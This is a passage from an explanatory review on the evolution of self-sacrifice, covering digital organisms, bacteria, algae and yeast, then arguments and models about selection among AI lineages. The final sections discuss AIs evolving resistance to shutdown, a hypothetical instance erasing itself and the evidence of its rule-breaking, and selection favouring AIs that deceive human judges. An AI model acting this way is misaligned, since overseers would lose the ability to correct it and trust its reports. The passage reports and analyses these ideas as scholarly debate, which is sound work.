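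A bottleneck helps to control cheaters, but groups with a single founder did worst. Goldsby and colleagues suggest that random sampling sometimes picked an inferior member, and a group with only one founder had no others to make up for it. These groups had no protected germ cells.

With larger samples, some groups came to contain several genetically distinct lineages that performed different operations. When the software copied whole groups, genomes within a group differed by about 33 instructions on average in 11 of 30 populations, while groups in 18 populations were much more uniform. A lineage that earned a higher reward ran faster and could have overwritten the others, but the group would then have been without their operations and lost its next contest.

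The faster lineages avoided this by spending more instructions on each offspring. For example, an organism running at four times the basic speed reproduces at the same rate as one running at twice the basic speed if it uses twice as many instructions per copy. Goldsby and colleagues found that lineages in the same group reproduced at more similar rates than lineages in different groups. To find out why, they stopped selecting between groups and let evolution continue for 10,000 updates. More than 85% of the organisms evolved a higher ratio of speed to instructions per copy, so competition between groups had kept this ratio lower.

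These organisms held back, which helped unrelated lineages, but their own lineages also benefited because the software copied the whole group together. Relatedness within the group was not necessary, because each lineage could reach a new group only if its companions did too. A similar shared fate links a cell to its mitochondria, which descend from bacteria.

### Groups without fixed boundaries

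In all these experiments, the software kept each group in its own compartment and controlled when the group reproduced. Moreno and Ofria (2022) removed the compartments in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*. All the cells lived on one grid of 60 × 60 squares. When a cell reproduced, its daughter took over a neighbouring square and killed any cell already there. The parent's program determined whether the daughter joined the parent's group or founded a new one, so every group began with one cell and contained only that cell's descendants.

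Cells could detect whether a neighbour belonged to their group and send it messages or resources. In some populations, groups of around 100 cells collected more resources per cell than smaller or larger ones. In others, every cell received the same amount regardless of its group. The researchers also varied whether a group could contain smaller subgroups, which gave four conditions with 40 populations each.

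Two forms of cooperation evolved under all four sets of conditions. Cells gave more resources to members of their own group than to outsiders, even when the recipient was neither a parent nor a daughter. Cells in the interior of a group also reproduced less than those at its edge. An interior cell that reproduces kills a member of its own group, while a cell at the edge can take space from outsiders.

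This happened even when belonging to a group did not bring a cell more resources. Moreno and Ofria suggest that reliable recognition of relatives may be enough when cells compete for space and move little. Taylor's model showed that living near relatives is not always sufficient, but females in that model shared their help equally across the patch, whereas these cells could selectively help relatives and compete with strangers.

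Self-destruction was less common. The researchers searched all the populations and found two strains whose cells killed themselves far more often than the rest. Self-destruction caused 2% of cell deaths in the first strain and 15% in the second. When the researchers disabled the self-killing instruction and let each altered strain compete with its original, the original won 18 of 20 contests for the first strain and all 20 for the second.

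The place and time of each death also mattered. Moreno and Ofria made cells of the altered strains die at random, at the rate observed in the originals, and the originals still won at least 18 of every 20 contests. Vostinar and colleagues had attached a benefit to self-destruction, a fivefold increase in speed, but Moreno and Ofria had not. The contests show that well-placed deaths helped these strains, but not exactly how. Moreno and Ofria describe their examples as anecdotal because they looked for striking cases. Two strains from 160 populations are evidence that useful self-destruction can evolve in such groups, but not that it usually does.

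In another strain, new groups formed inside the parent group and replaced it. When the researchers disabled the instructions that produced these inner groups, the altered strain lost all 20 contests against the original. Reproducing this way sacrifices the parent group, much as some plants die after producing seed.

The rules made this a smaller sacrifice than it might seem. In an earlier version of the study (2021), Moreno and Ofria explain that they imposed ageing on the groups to make room for new ones. After a set number of steps, cells could no longer add members to their group, and soon afterwards they could no longer collect resources through it, so an old group had little left to lose. Moreno and Ofria call this scheme "heavy-handed" because it enforces death instead of letting it evolve. The deaths of old groups in these populations are therefore not evidence that selection favours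 a limited lifespan.

### Does sterility have to be permanent?

In the dirty-work experiment, Goldsby and colleagues let evolution determine whether cells became sterile, but they made all descendants of a sterile cell sterile too. A body could instead use cells as workers for a while and let their descendants become germ cells later. In *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, Gao, Park and colleagues used a mathematical model to find out when permanent sterility is better than this temporary kind.

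Each organism in the model starts as one germ cell. All its cells divide at the same time, so after n rounds it has 2ⁿ cells. At each division, a daughter cell may switch from its parent's role, germ or soma, to the other. The organism inherits the probabilities of these switches. At the end, every germ cell becomes a new organism and all the somatic cells die. Somatic cells reduce the number of offspring but can make the organism grow faster.

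If every organism leaves G offspring after time T, the population grows at the rate

λ = ln(G) / T

Suppose that an organism without soma takes ten units of time to grow to 1,024 cells, all of which become offspring. An organism of the same size in which half the final cells are soma leaves 512 offspring. It multiplies as fast as the first if it finishes growing in nine units, since ln(512)/9 equals ln(1,024)/10. An organism that grows to 32 cells in five units would have to finish in four to make up for the same proportional loss. The larger organism therefore has to cut its growth time by 10%, and the smaller one by 20%.

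Changing roles also takes time in the model. If a tenth of the cells in one round each produce one daughter with a different role, and the delay parameter for a change is 5, that round takes 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 times as long. Gao and colleagues tried many delays and many relationships between the share of soma and the speed of growth. For each combination, they searched for the strategy with the highest growth rate.

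When changing roles carried no penalty, permanent soma, in which worker cells cannot turn back into germ cells, was never the best strategy. An organism with flexible cells could have many workers early in life, when they sped up growth, and then turn them back into germ cells before reproducing. With permanent soma, having many workers early meant having fewer offspring later. When each change of role caused a delay, permanent soma sometimes did better, because flexible strategies changed roles more often. The result was similar when each change carried a risk of fatal cancer instead of a delay.

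Permanent soma also required that even a few workers make a substantial difference, since the organism would have only a few for much of its growth. When leaving the germ line and returning to it carried the same penalty, permanent soma evolved only in organisms of at least 64 cells. At 32 cells, it evolved occasionally when the penalty for returning was twice the penalty for leaving, and became likely only when the difference was extreme.

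This seems to conflict with the dirty-work experiment, in which most cells became sterile in multicells of no more than 25 cells, but two differences probably explain the discrepancy. First, a worker that returned to the germ line after dozens of damaging operations would have passed its mutations to a whole new multicell, so returning would have been very harmful. Second, every cell that becomes soma in the model means one fewer offspring, whereas a digital multicell needed only one founder at a time and could reproduce just as fast with seven fertile cells as with 25.

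The model assumes that a cell's chance of changing roles stays the same throughout the organism's growth. This puts permanent soma at a disadvantage, because the organism cannot produce its workers when they are most useful. The model also assumes that all cells divide together, which favors permanent soma. When Gao and colleagues let cells divide at different times, permanent soma evolved much less often and required larger bodies.

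Other theory suggests that a body's shape matters as well as its size. According to Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), specialisation is usually favoured only if it makes the group more productive than it would be if each member supplied its own needs. In earlier models, this happened most readily when each additional unit of a specialist's effort brought a larger return than the last. Gao and colleagues credit Yanni's team with showing that constraints on how cells connect can favour specialisation even when returns diminish.

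The predicted effect of size broadly matches the pattern in the Volvocales, a group of green algae. One species forms colonies of up to 16 cells and has no permanent workers. In a species with 128 cells, half are sterile, and in *Volvox carteri*, most of the roughly 10,000 cells are. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that most of their natural examples come from this group, although they did not design the model around it.

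## Comparison with self-sacrifice in living organisms

A sterile cell in *Volvox* dies with its body, but the body's offspring carry its genes. Single-celled organisms have no larger body to benefit, yet many also kill themselves. According to American Scientist's *Dying Generously* (2011), biologists have found programmed cell death in fungi, protozoans, algae and bacteria. The dying cells use energy to shrink and cut up their own DNA, often under stresses they might have survived. Nobody wrote a death instruction for these organisms, so studying them can show whether self-sacrifice follows the same pattern outside a computer.

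### Bacteria that burst to release a toxin

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* burst to release colicins, toxins that kill other strains. These bacteria were the model for the exploding programs in Avida.

Chao and Levin (1981) found that the success of colicin producers depended on where they grew. In soft agar, a jelly that holds cells in place, each colony grows from a single cell. Colicin from a colony killed the sensitive bacteria around it, and the colony got the food in the cleared zone, which made up for its slower growth. In a shaken liquid, the same food would be available to every cell. *Temperate Bacterial Viruses as Double-Edged Swords in Bacterial Warfare* reports that producers of one colicin gain in liquid only if they are common enough, but gain in structured habitats even when they start rare.

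Keeping strains apart can also protect the sensitive cells. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* describes theory and large-scale experiments in which some mixing helps the producers, because their toxin then reaches a larger number of sensitive cells. If each strain grows in its own large patch, the toxin kills only along the borders.

In *The evolution of mass cell suicide in bacterial warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) filmed colonies attacking each other with DNA-damaging toxins called colicins, and about 94% of cells at the boundary between colonies burst. The DNA damage triggers an emergency response in which a cell makes its own colicin and releases it by bursting. When the researchers exposed *E. coli* that could not burst to the same toxin, those cells died anyway. A cell that bursts therefore loses no future offspring, so any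 benefit to its surviving clones is enough for selection to favor bursting. Granato and Foster note that mass suicide is not the norm among bacteria, and they expect it in *E. coli* only when the enemy's toxin damages DNA. Some other colicins kill by making holes in the cell, which does not trigger the response.

### Bacteria that die when a virus infects them

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It copies itself inside a cell, then bursts the cell and spreads to others. If the cell dies before the copies are finished, its neighbours escape infection.

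*Altruism can evolve when relatedness is low* (Refardt, Bergmiller and Kümmerli, 2013) reports that selection favoured suicide by infected cells even when their relatedness to the survivors approached zero, because an infected cell was unlikely to reproduce anyway. If an infected cell has a 1% chance of recovering and leaving one offspring, and its early death saves five offspring among its neighbours, then suicide spreads at any relatedness above 0.01/5, or 0.002.

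Carrying the machinery for suicide can reduce fitness much more than using it does. Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2013), in *Evolution of suicide as a defence strategy against pathogens*, examined an *E. coli* gene called Lit. Its protein stays inactive until it meets a protein from the head of certain phages. The Lit protein then cuts a molecule the cell needs for making proteins, and the cell dies before the phage can finish copying itself. To confirm that this was suicide and not resistance, the researchers added enough phage to infect every cell. The cultures with Lit collapsed sooner than those without it.

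They first worked out what should happen in a well-mixed population. Let f be the share of bacteria with the gene, g the rate at which bacteria reproduce, and k the fraction by which the gene slows reproduction. Then

rate of change of f = −k g f(1 − f)

This is never positive. Suicides reduce the amount of phage, but carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, so the gene is at best neutral. In a population spread over a surface, two more terms appear, because carriers may have more empty space beside them and may meet fewer phages when their neighbours are also carriers that stop the infection.

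The researchers tested this by growing equal numbers of bacteria with and without Lit on agar plates. They used tattooing needles to place phage at spots about 3 mm apart, then left some plates alone and shook others with steel beads to mix the colonies. They measured fitness as the final ratio of carriers to non-carriers divided by the starting ratio, so a value above 1 means the gene spread.

Without phage, the gene's fitness averaged 0.29, which would take it from 50% of the population to about 22%. With phage, its fitness averaged 2.81 after 30 seconds of shaking, enough to take it from 50% to 74%. Even with phage, the gene lost ground on undisturbed plates, where the phage barely spreads, and on plates shaken for a day under a layer of liquid, where too much mixing scatters the carriers.

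Each treatment had only three plates, and the 95% confidence interval for the favourable result is 0.93 to 4.69, which just includes no change. The overall effect of mixing was still statistically significant and agreed with the simulations. Berngruber and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an artificial suicide system gave bacteria an advantage in soft agar but not in liquid. In Iranzo and colleagues' simulations in *Immunity, suicide or both?*, suicide likewise evolved only in structured populations with limited long-distance movement.

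These results are compatible with Refardt's. Most of the disadvantage of Lit came from the gene slowing the growth of healthy cells. The researchers had made the cells produce unusually large amounts of the protein, so the natural gene is probably less of a burden.

### Insect workers

Sterile insect workers were an early test of the same reasoning. Like an animal that has finished breeding, a sterile worker has no offspring to lose. Barreto Filho notes in *Kin selection* that Darwin considered social insects a potentially "insuperable difficulty" for natural selection. Berngruber and colleagues cite observations that dying ants and sick honeybees leave their nests, which may keep an infection from spreading. Granato and Foster compare their bursting bacteria to insects that die attacking an enemy, because both have little chance of reproducing.

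### Algae that die in different ways

Pierre Durand, Armin Rashidi and Richard Michod tested whether how a cell dies affects its neighbours, using *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled relative of *Volvox*. According to *American Scientist*, they heated one culture to 50°C for ten minutes, which started the cells' death programme, and killed another with high-pitched sound, which tore the cells apart too quickly for the programme to run. A third culture grew normally. They then added the liquid from each culture to fresh cultures of the same alga.

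Liquid from cells that underwent programmed death made the new cells grow faster than fresh nutrient broth did, and at some concentrations it doubled a culture's growth over four days. Liquid from the torn cells slowed growth, probably because it contained toxic substances such as intact chlorophyll. Frank Madeo, who studies cell death in yeast, pointed out that the cells given liquid from programmed death may have been dying less often rather than growing faster.

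In a second experiment, described in *Programmed death in a unicellular organism has species-specific fitness effects*, Durand, Choudhury and colleagues (2014) found that programmed death helped other members of the same species and slowed the growth of different species. Researchers have not yet identified all the substances involved. *A recipe for death*, a 2023 commentary, notes that liquid from heat-killed *Chlamydomonas* protects living cells against a chemical stress, but that the protective molecules are unknown.

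These experiments compare two ways of dying, so they measure part of the benefit to relatives (b in Hamilton's rule) but not the reproduction the cell loses by dying (c). If a cell is certain to die, an orderly death is better for its relatives than a messy one. If it might recover, whether it should die depends on its chance of recovery, which the experiments did not measure. Helping the same species is also not quite the same as helping kin, because the help may reach cells with and without the death programme equally.

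### Yeast clusters that break where cells die

In the bacterial and algal experiments, the organisms already had a means of suicide. In an experiment with yeast, researchers repeatedly kept the cells that sank fastest in a test tube. Daughter cells that stayed attached to their mothers formed clusters, which were heavier and sank faster. Within 60 days, clusters had replaced single cells in all ten populations. The clusters then evolved a higher rate of programmed cell death.

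It was puzzling that selection for fast sinking would favour cell death. Each cell in a cluster is joined only to its mother and daughters, so when a dead cell breaks a link, the cluster splits in two, and the smaller pieces sink more slowly. Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014) built a model to find out why cell death would be favoured, in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*.

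If every cell in the model keeps dividing, the space near the centre of the cluster is full by the twelfth round of division, and cells there cannot move outwards because they are attached to their mothers. Real yeast cells also seldom have more than a few attachments. If the limit is three, a cell attached to three others cannot divide again until one of them dies and the link breaks. The cluster loses one cell, which may already have stopped dividing, and the new daughter starts a branch that could contain 1, 2, 4 and then 7 cells over the next four rounds.

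Simulated populations with higher death rates therefore ended with more living cells. When the death rate could evolve under repeated selection for size, it rose over about as many transfers as in the laboratory. A higher death rate gave no advantage when only clusters close to the maximum possible size survived, because splitting was then fatal.

The model makes the benefit of dying plausible without assuming any special reward for it, but it does not fully match the yeast. The pieces that broke off were much smaller in the simulations than in the experiment. Libby and colleagues also assumed plentiful food, so living cells could quickly replace a dead one. In poor conditions, high death rates would probably do worse.

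### Death as a by-product

A trait that benefits neighbours did not necessarily evolve because of that benefit. Nedelcu, Driscoll and colleagues (2011), in *On the Paradigm of Altruistic Suicide in the Unicellular World*, argue that cell death in single-celled organisms may instead be a side effect of mechanisms that selection maintains because they help cells survive. Their co-authors included Durand and Rashidi, who had run the first algal experiment.

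Many proteins involved in cell death also have other functions. Yeast cells without a metacaspase, an enzyme linked to cell death, survived conditions that killed ordinary cells. They did better at first, but they accumulated more mutations, could not regrow in fresh food after ageing, and were eventually outcompeted by ordinary yeast. Some researchers concluded that cell death benefits a population by removing damaged members. Nedelcu and colleagues point out that the enzyme may also have directly benefited each cell. Yeast without it contains more damaged protein even without stress. Selection among individual cells could therefore preserve the enzyme even if the deaths did not benefit other cells.

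Finding the enzymes involved in programmed cell death does not explain why it exists. Lambert, de Carpentier and colleagues (2023) showed in *Type II metacaspase mediates light-dependent programmed cell death in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* that a metacaspase enzyme takes part in the alga's death, but they still called the existence of self-destruction in single-celled organisms "quite enigmatic".

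The machinery for programmed cell death may have evolved from genes that harmed cells. Some plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA found in bacteria, carry genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote. A daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid runs out of antidote and dies, so the surviving cells are those that still carry it. Some biologists think that cells later put such systems to their own use, and that the cell death machinery in animals, plants and fungi came from the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria.

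Self-destruction that began as a harmful by-product of useful machinery could later become altruistic. If a signal from neighbours happened to trigger the machinery, and the resulting deaths helped relatives, selection could strengthen the response. Cheating would be difficult, because a mutant without the machinery would also lose the machinery's useful functions. Darwin explained the honeybee's sting in a similar way, as an organ that first had another use and now benefits the colony, although stinging often kills the bee.

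Nedelcu and colleagues also question whether the help reaches relatives. When a bloom of marine algae collapses, bacteria and other species multiply, which suggests that much of the released food goes to them rather than to the algae's relatives. Living among clones doesn't guarantee a high r either, because r depends on the differences within a population, as it does for the near-identical programs in Avida. *Toxin–antitoxins and sigma factors may optimize the fitness of free-living bacteria* (2025) argues that r in bacterial populations is close to 1 because bacteria reproduce by dividing, but division alone doesn't establish this.

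### What the digital experiments can answer

Nedelcu and colleagues proposed several ways to separate the two explanations. Researchers could grow cells for many generations without triggering death, supply the benefit of death from outside, or mix the population so that relatives no longer stay together. Under these conditions, the machinery should deteriorate if it persists only because death helps relatives, but remain if it persists because of its other functions.

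In Avida experiments on cell death, self-destruction almost disappeared when Vostinar and colleagues removed the benefit to relatives. But their death instruction had no other use, so it could not have persisted as a by-product of another function. The result therefore counters the claim that kin selection is too weak to produce self-destruction. It does not show whether kin selection is why living cells destroy themselves. A closer test of that question would give the same instruction a second, useful effect and check whether programs kept it after their deaths stopped helping other programs.

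This is the difference between a sufficient cause and a historical one. A dropped match can burn down a house, but a particular house may have burned down because of faulty wiring. To find the historical cause of programmed cell death, biologists need evidence about when its genes appeared, what they first did, and whether selection later changed them for their effects on relatives. In a 2018 talk, Durand judged that programmed cell death is adaptive but that evidence for such a response in the past was limited. The dispute over programmed ageing faces the same difficulty.

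Competition experiments with bacteria show that an existing suicide gene can spread under certain conditions, but they do not show that it first spread under those conditions. The suicide gene *lit*, for example, lies in the remains of an old phage that inserted itself into the *E. coli* genome. It may have reached many bacteria by infection while that phage was still active.

The clearest similarity between digital and living organisms is that self-sacrifice has to benefit relatives to evolve. Colicin producers and bacteria with Lit do better where their relatives stay nearby, and the death instruction in Avida spread when its benefit went to kin but not when every neighbour received it. In both cases, self-sacrifice also evolves more easily when the individual has little reproduction left, as with infected bacteria and the simulated agents that let relatives eat them in old age.

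The amounts are not comparable. Vostinar and colleagues set a fivefold increase in speed for the whole experiment, whereas the value of a bacterium's suicide changes with the epidemic. It is low when phage are scarce, and it could vanish if the phage evolved a head protein that no longer activated Lit. Unlike Avida's programs, bacteria can also evolve ordinary resistance, which protects them without killing them and might eventually replace suicide.

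## Arguments and models about selection among AI lineages

Bacteria and digital organisms copy themselves, whereas AI models spread because companies train them, customers pay for them and engineers copy the files. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of selection will produce AI systems that protect themselves. The answer depends partly on whether copying preserves one running program, the file it runs from, the method for building it, or the goal it pursues.

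### Competition between developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems are likely to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many systems that differ from one another. They base new systems on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures and data that worked before. Some systems spread further than others because users prefer them and competitors imitate them.

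Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He expects companies and armies to hand over more decisions to AI systems, because those that refuse will fall behind. One company might tell its system never to break the law, while a rival tells its own only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will usually perform better, and other companies will copy it. Careful developers cannot prevent this by building restrained systems if those systems are replaced by less restrained ones.

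Self-preservation could spread in the same way, even among systems with no wish to survive. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so involved in a company's daily work that removing it would be very disruptive. The company is more likely to keep the second system, which can then spread further. A system might also persuade its operators that an off switch makes it less reliable.

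Hendrycks considers it true by definition that an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate. This is too strong, because a system that is switched off more often can still spread more if enough copies are made, just as an annual plant can outgrow a perennial by producing more seeds. Suppose customers order three copies of a system they can easily remove for every copy of one they cannot. If they switch off half of the easily removed copies within a year and none of the others, the easily removed system still has 1.5 copies for every copy of the other. Being hard to switch off is an advantage only if it does not put off too many customers.

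### Kin and group selection among AIs

Hendrycks also asks whether the processes that produce altruism in animals could make AIs kind to humans. Reciprocity would work only while humans had something useful to offer. Kin selection would favour helping other AIs, since saving a human does not spread an AI's own information. Group selection tends to produce cooperation within groups and hostility between them, as in chimpanzees. It would favour including humans in a group of AIs only if they made the group more successful. Hendrycks therefore expects both kin selection and group selection to turn AIs against humans.

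The paper reverses Hamilton's rule by stating that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. Correcting this does not improve the outlook for humans, because if relatedness is zero, selection will not favour help that costs the helper anything.

A more serious problem is that Hendrycks treats relatedness as overall similarity, remarking that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. But r depends on differences within a competing population. If two companies' models compete for customers, a copy of one model is much more likely than a random competitor to share its distinctive traits, so r is high between copies of the same model. It is negative between copies of rival models, however similar the models are. Kin selection could therefore lead copies of one model to help each other against a rival model, but it gives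 no reason for AIs in general to side with each other.

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and this includes nepotism. By this definition, a running copy is selfish if it shuts itself down so that its other copies can spread. The argument therefore implies that AIs will have little concern for humans, but not that every running copy will protect itself.

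### Breeding or blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that this is enough to produce selfishness. They argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but most are friendly because people have seldom let aggressive dogs breed.

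In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral once they escape and choose their own mates. By this test AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release, and companies hurry to retrain chatbots that behave dangerously. Competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think dangerous. Armies also compete, but they want weapons that obey them.

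The comparison with airlines is weaker where customers cannot see the danger. A crash is obvious, but an AI system that only appears safe may sell as well as one that is safe, because customers, like breeders, can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks includes appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Selection arose this way in Tierra, where programs competed for memory and processing time and parasites evolved. The distinction is similar to Boudry and Friederich's, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI development is closer to moving from the first kind of scenario to the second than Boudry and Friederich do. One of their examples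 of a move towards ecosystem scenarios is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. Agents that improve also become better at modifying agents.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming problems that decide which agents have offspring. The essay also quotes and answers several objections that Müller and colleagues make to the comparison with domestic animals:

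- Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which do not affect their control over the animal. Developers select AIs for intelligence, which could reduce human control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.
- Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no central breeder exists. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred in different directions, which makes it less likely that one dangerous type will take over everywhere.
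- Platforms may later select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and attackers for offensive capability, even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that people are still breeding these systems for human purposes, much as tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

The chess comparison is weak evidence about systems that can run other software or contact people, because a chess program can act only within its game. The reply about platforms and attackers also depends on treating human selection and selection for survival as alternatives. Suppose a spammer releases a hundred programs, waits a week and copies those that nobody has managed to remove. The spammer controls which programs reproduce, but the procedure selects directly for survival.

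Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to remove evolving AIs would select for those that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems will probably reproduce without supervision at some point, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AIs would help the defenders.

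Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. In a later exchange of letters, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, quote the criticism that they "overstated" how close the danger is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay affordable protection against serious harm. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". The release adds that AIs could improve by design and pass on what they had learned, without waiting for random mutations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Without such thresholds, it is hard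 to judge how near the danger is.

### An argument that does not need selection

AI systems might also preserve themselves because doing so helps them achieve their goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This argument could apply to a single machine with no rivals, ancestors or copies, so showing that AI development resembles dog breeding does not refute it.

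Boudry treats Omohundro's argument separately and finds it weak and speculative. Boudry holds that a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The battery-powered robots that Floreano and Keller described are a partial counterexample, since they evolved to recharge even though their score did not reward it directly. The robots had no explicit goals, so their behaviour does not confirm Omohundro's argument, but it does show that selection for a task can produce self-preserving behaviour that nobody asked for.

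According to the argument from goals, survival matters to an AI only as a means to its goals. A robot whose sole goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to resist being switched off if its owner also plans to cancel the coffee, but not if another robot will deliver it just as well.

### What an AI would preserve

Selection can favour resistance to being switched off only if later copies inherit the tendency to resist. Suppose a company starts a thousand instances (running copies) of a model from the same file of weights, the numbers set by training. An instance that manages to run longer than the others does not change the file, so the next thousand will be no better at staying on. For selection to act on single instances, each would need something of its own to pass on, such as a memory or a modified program.

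Selection among different sets of weights can favour instances that stop readily. Suppose two companies each run a model on 1,000 machines. Instances of model A stop when they finish a task, which frees the machine for a new copy. Instances of model B keep running, so idle ones always occupy 300 machines. A does 1,000 units of work while B does 700. If customers divide the next 2,000 machines in proportion to the work done, A gets about 1,176 and B about 824. A's instances run for less time on average, but its weights spread to more machines. The result would be different if customers who stopped an instance usually went on to abandon the model, as in the entangled system.

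A company may also delete old weights and train a new model with the same method, so the design continues without the weights. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance too. A goal could continue even in a successor with a completely different design.

| What continues | When one instance is about to end | What would threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| An instance with its own memory | Resisting is favoured | Stopping or erasing that instance |
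| Weights | Accepting is favoured if it leads to more copies elsewhere | Deleting or retraining every copy |
| Design | Accepting is favoured if it leads to further use of the design | Developers changing to another method |
| Goal | There is no reason to resist if another system will pursue the goal as well | Changing the goal or stopping every system that pursues it |

An instance that accepts being stopped could still belong to a model that resists retraining. To distinguish such a model from one that also accepts retraining, a test has to vary what survives after the instance ends.

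In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Emulations are programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. Because they would be easy to copy, one emulation could have many relatives that started out identical and later diverged. An emulation would presumably start with a human fear of death, which selection among groups of copies would have to overcome.

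AI systems that are altruistic towards their copies may not be altruistic towards humans. Shulman thought that close coordination among groups of copies could help solve global problems but could also make it easier for these groups to override human values. For example, an instance about to be caught breaking a rule might erase itself and the evidence so that its developer would keep the model in use. The copies would receive the benefit, in Hamilton's terms, and humans would lose a chance to correct the model, even though the instance had shown no attachment to its own survival.

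### When AIs design their successors

Biological models usually assume small, random mutations, but an AI that designs its own successor could change almost everything at once. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as a branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give those successors. Every round consists of new programs, even if some are exact copies of earlier ones, so a program can continue only through its descendants.

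Let Z(s) be the size of a program's lineage after s rounds, starting from one unit. The lineage exponent is the value that

Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. It is the factor by which the lineage multiplies per round in the long run, or the geometric mean of the average fitness in each round.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.5. After four rounds A's lineage is still larger, at 4.0 units to 3.4. After five rounds B's lineage leads by 5.1 to 4.4, and after twenty it is about 120 times as large as A's. B has only a third of A's immediate fitness, but its lineage grows larger in the long run because its lineage exponent is 1.5 and A's is 1.1.

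Fitness can also fall indefinitely if each program designs only one successor and each successor is slightly worse than the last, because selection then has no alternatives to act on. Harris acknowledges that designing worse successors seems strange for an AI, but notes that a temporary decline might be necessary for later success.

Harris adds two conditions to guarantee that fitness rises. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further copies of itself. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or come arbitrarily close to. This works because locked copies preserve each improvement, like the wheels that stay in place in Arthur's lock.

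A weaker condition requires a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as its parent. This guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the maximum fitness. If η is 0.1 and the maximum fitness is 2, the guaranteed minimum is 0.2, so the population could shrink by 80% per round.

Locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population, so the model appears to favour the preservation of designs. But Harris assumes from the start that every program can make such copies, and no particular design has to last. In one of Harris's examples, each new design is slightly fitter than the one before, so its locked copies outgrow all the earlier ones, and then later designs outgrow them.

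The model also shows how breeding could favor deception. Suppose that a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving the people who judge it, and that the two traits vary independently. Harris proves that both traits approach their maximum if the locking condition holds and fitness is bounded. For example, an honest program with 10 points for ability multiplies by 10 per round, while an equally able program with 2 extra points for deception multiplies by 12. If both copy themselves exactly and start with equal numbers, there will be about 9 honest programs for every 100 deceptive ones after 13 rounds.

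Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. The result also depends on assuming that deception increases fitness. If people reliably detected deception and withdrew resources, selection would work against it.

The model leaves out communication, alliances and conflict between programs, so it cannot show whether copies would sacrifice themselves for one another. Harris mentions altruism towards kin as a subject for later work.

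### Helping humans as protection against shared failures

In Harris's model, the programs do not affect the people who allocate the computing power. Lo and Zhao add this effect and ask when selection would favour AIs that help humans. Their model does not assume that AIs care about humans or plan to cooperate with them.

In this model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is all the instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. In a normal cycle of training and deployment, a "self-directed" instance uses all its resources to create more instances, while an "aligned" instance uses a share c of its resources to serve humans and so creates fewer.

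Instances of one lineage can also fail together because they share weights, data or infrastructure. Lo and Zhao point out that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. In the model, such a failure hits every instance with probability p per cycle. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately humans reward help.

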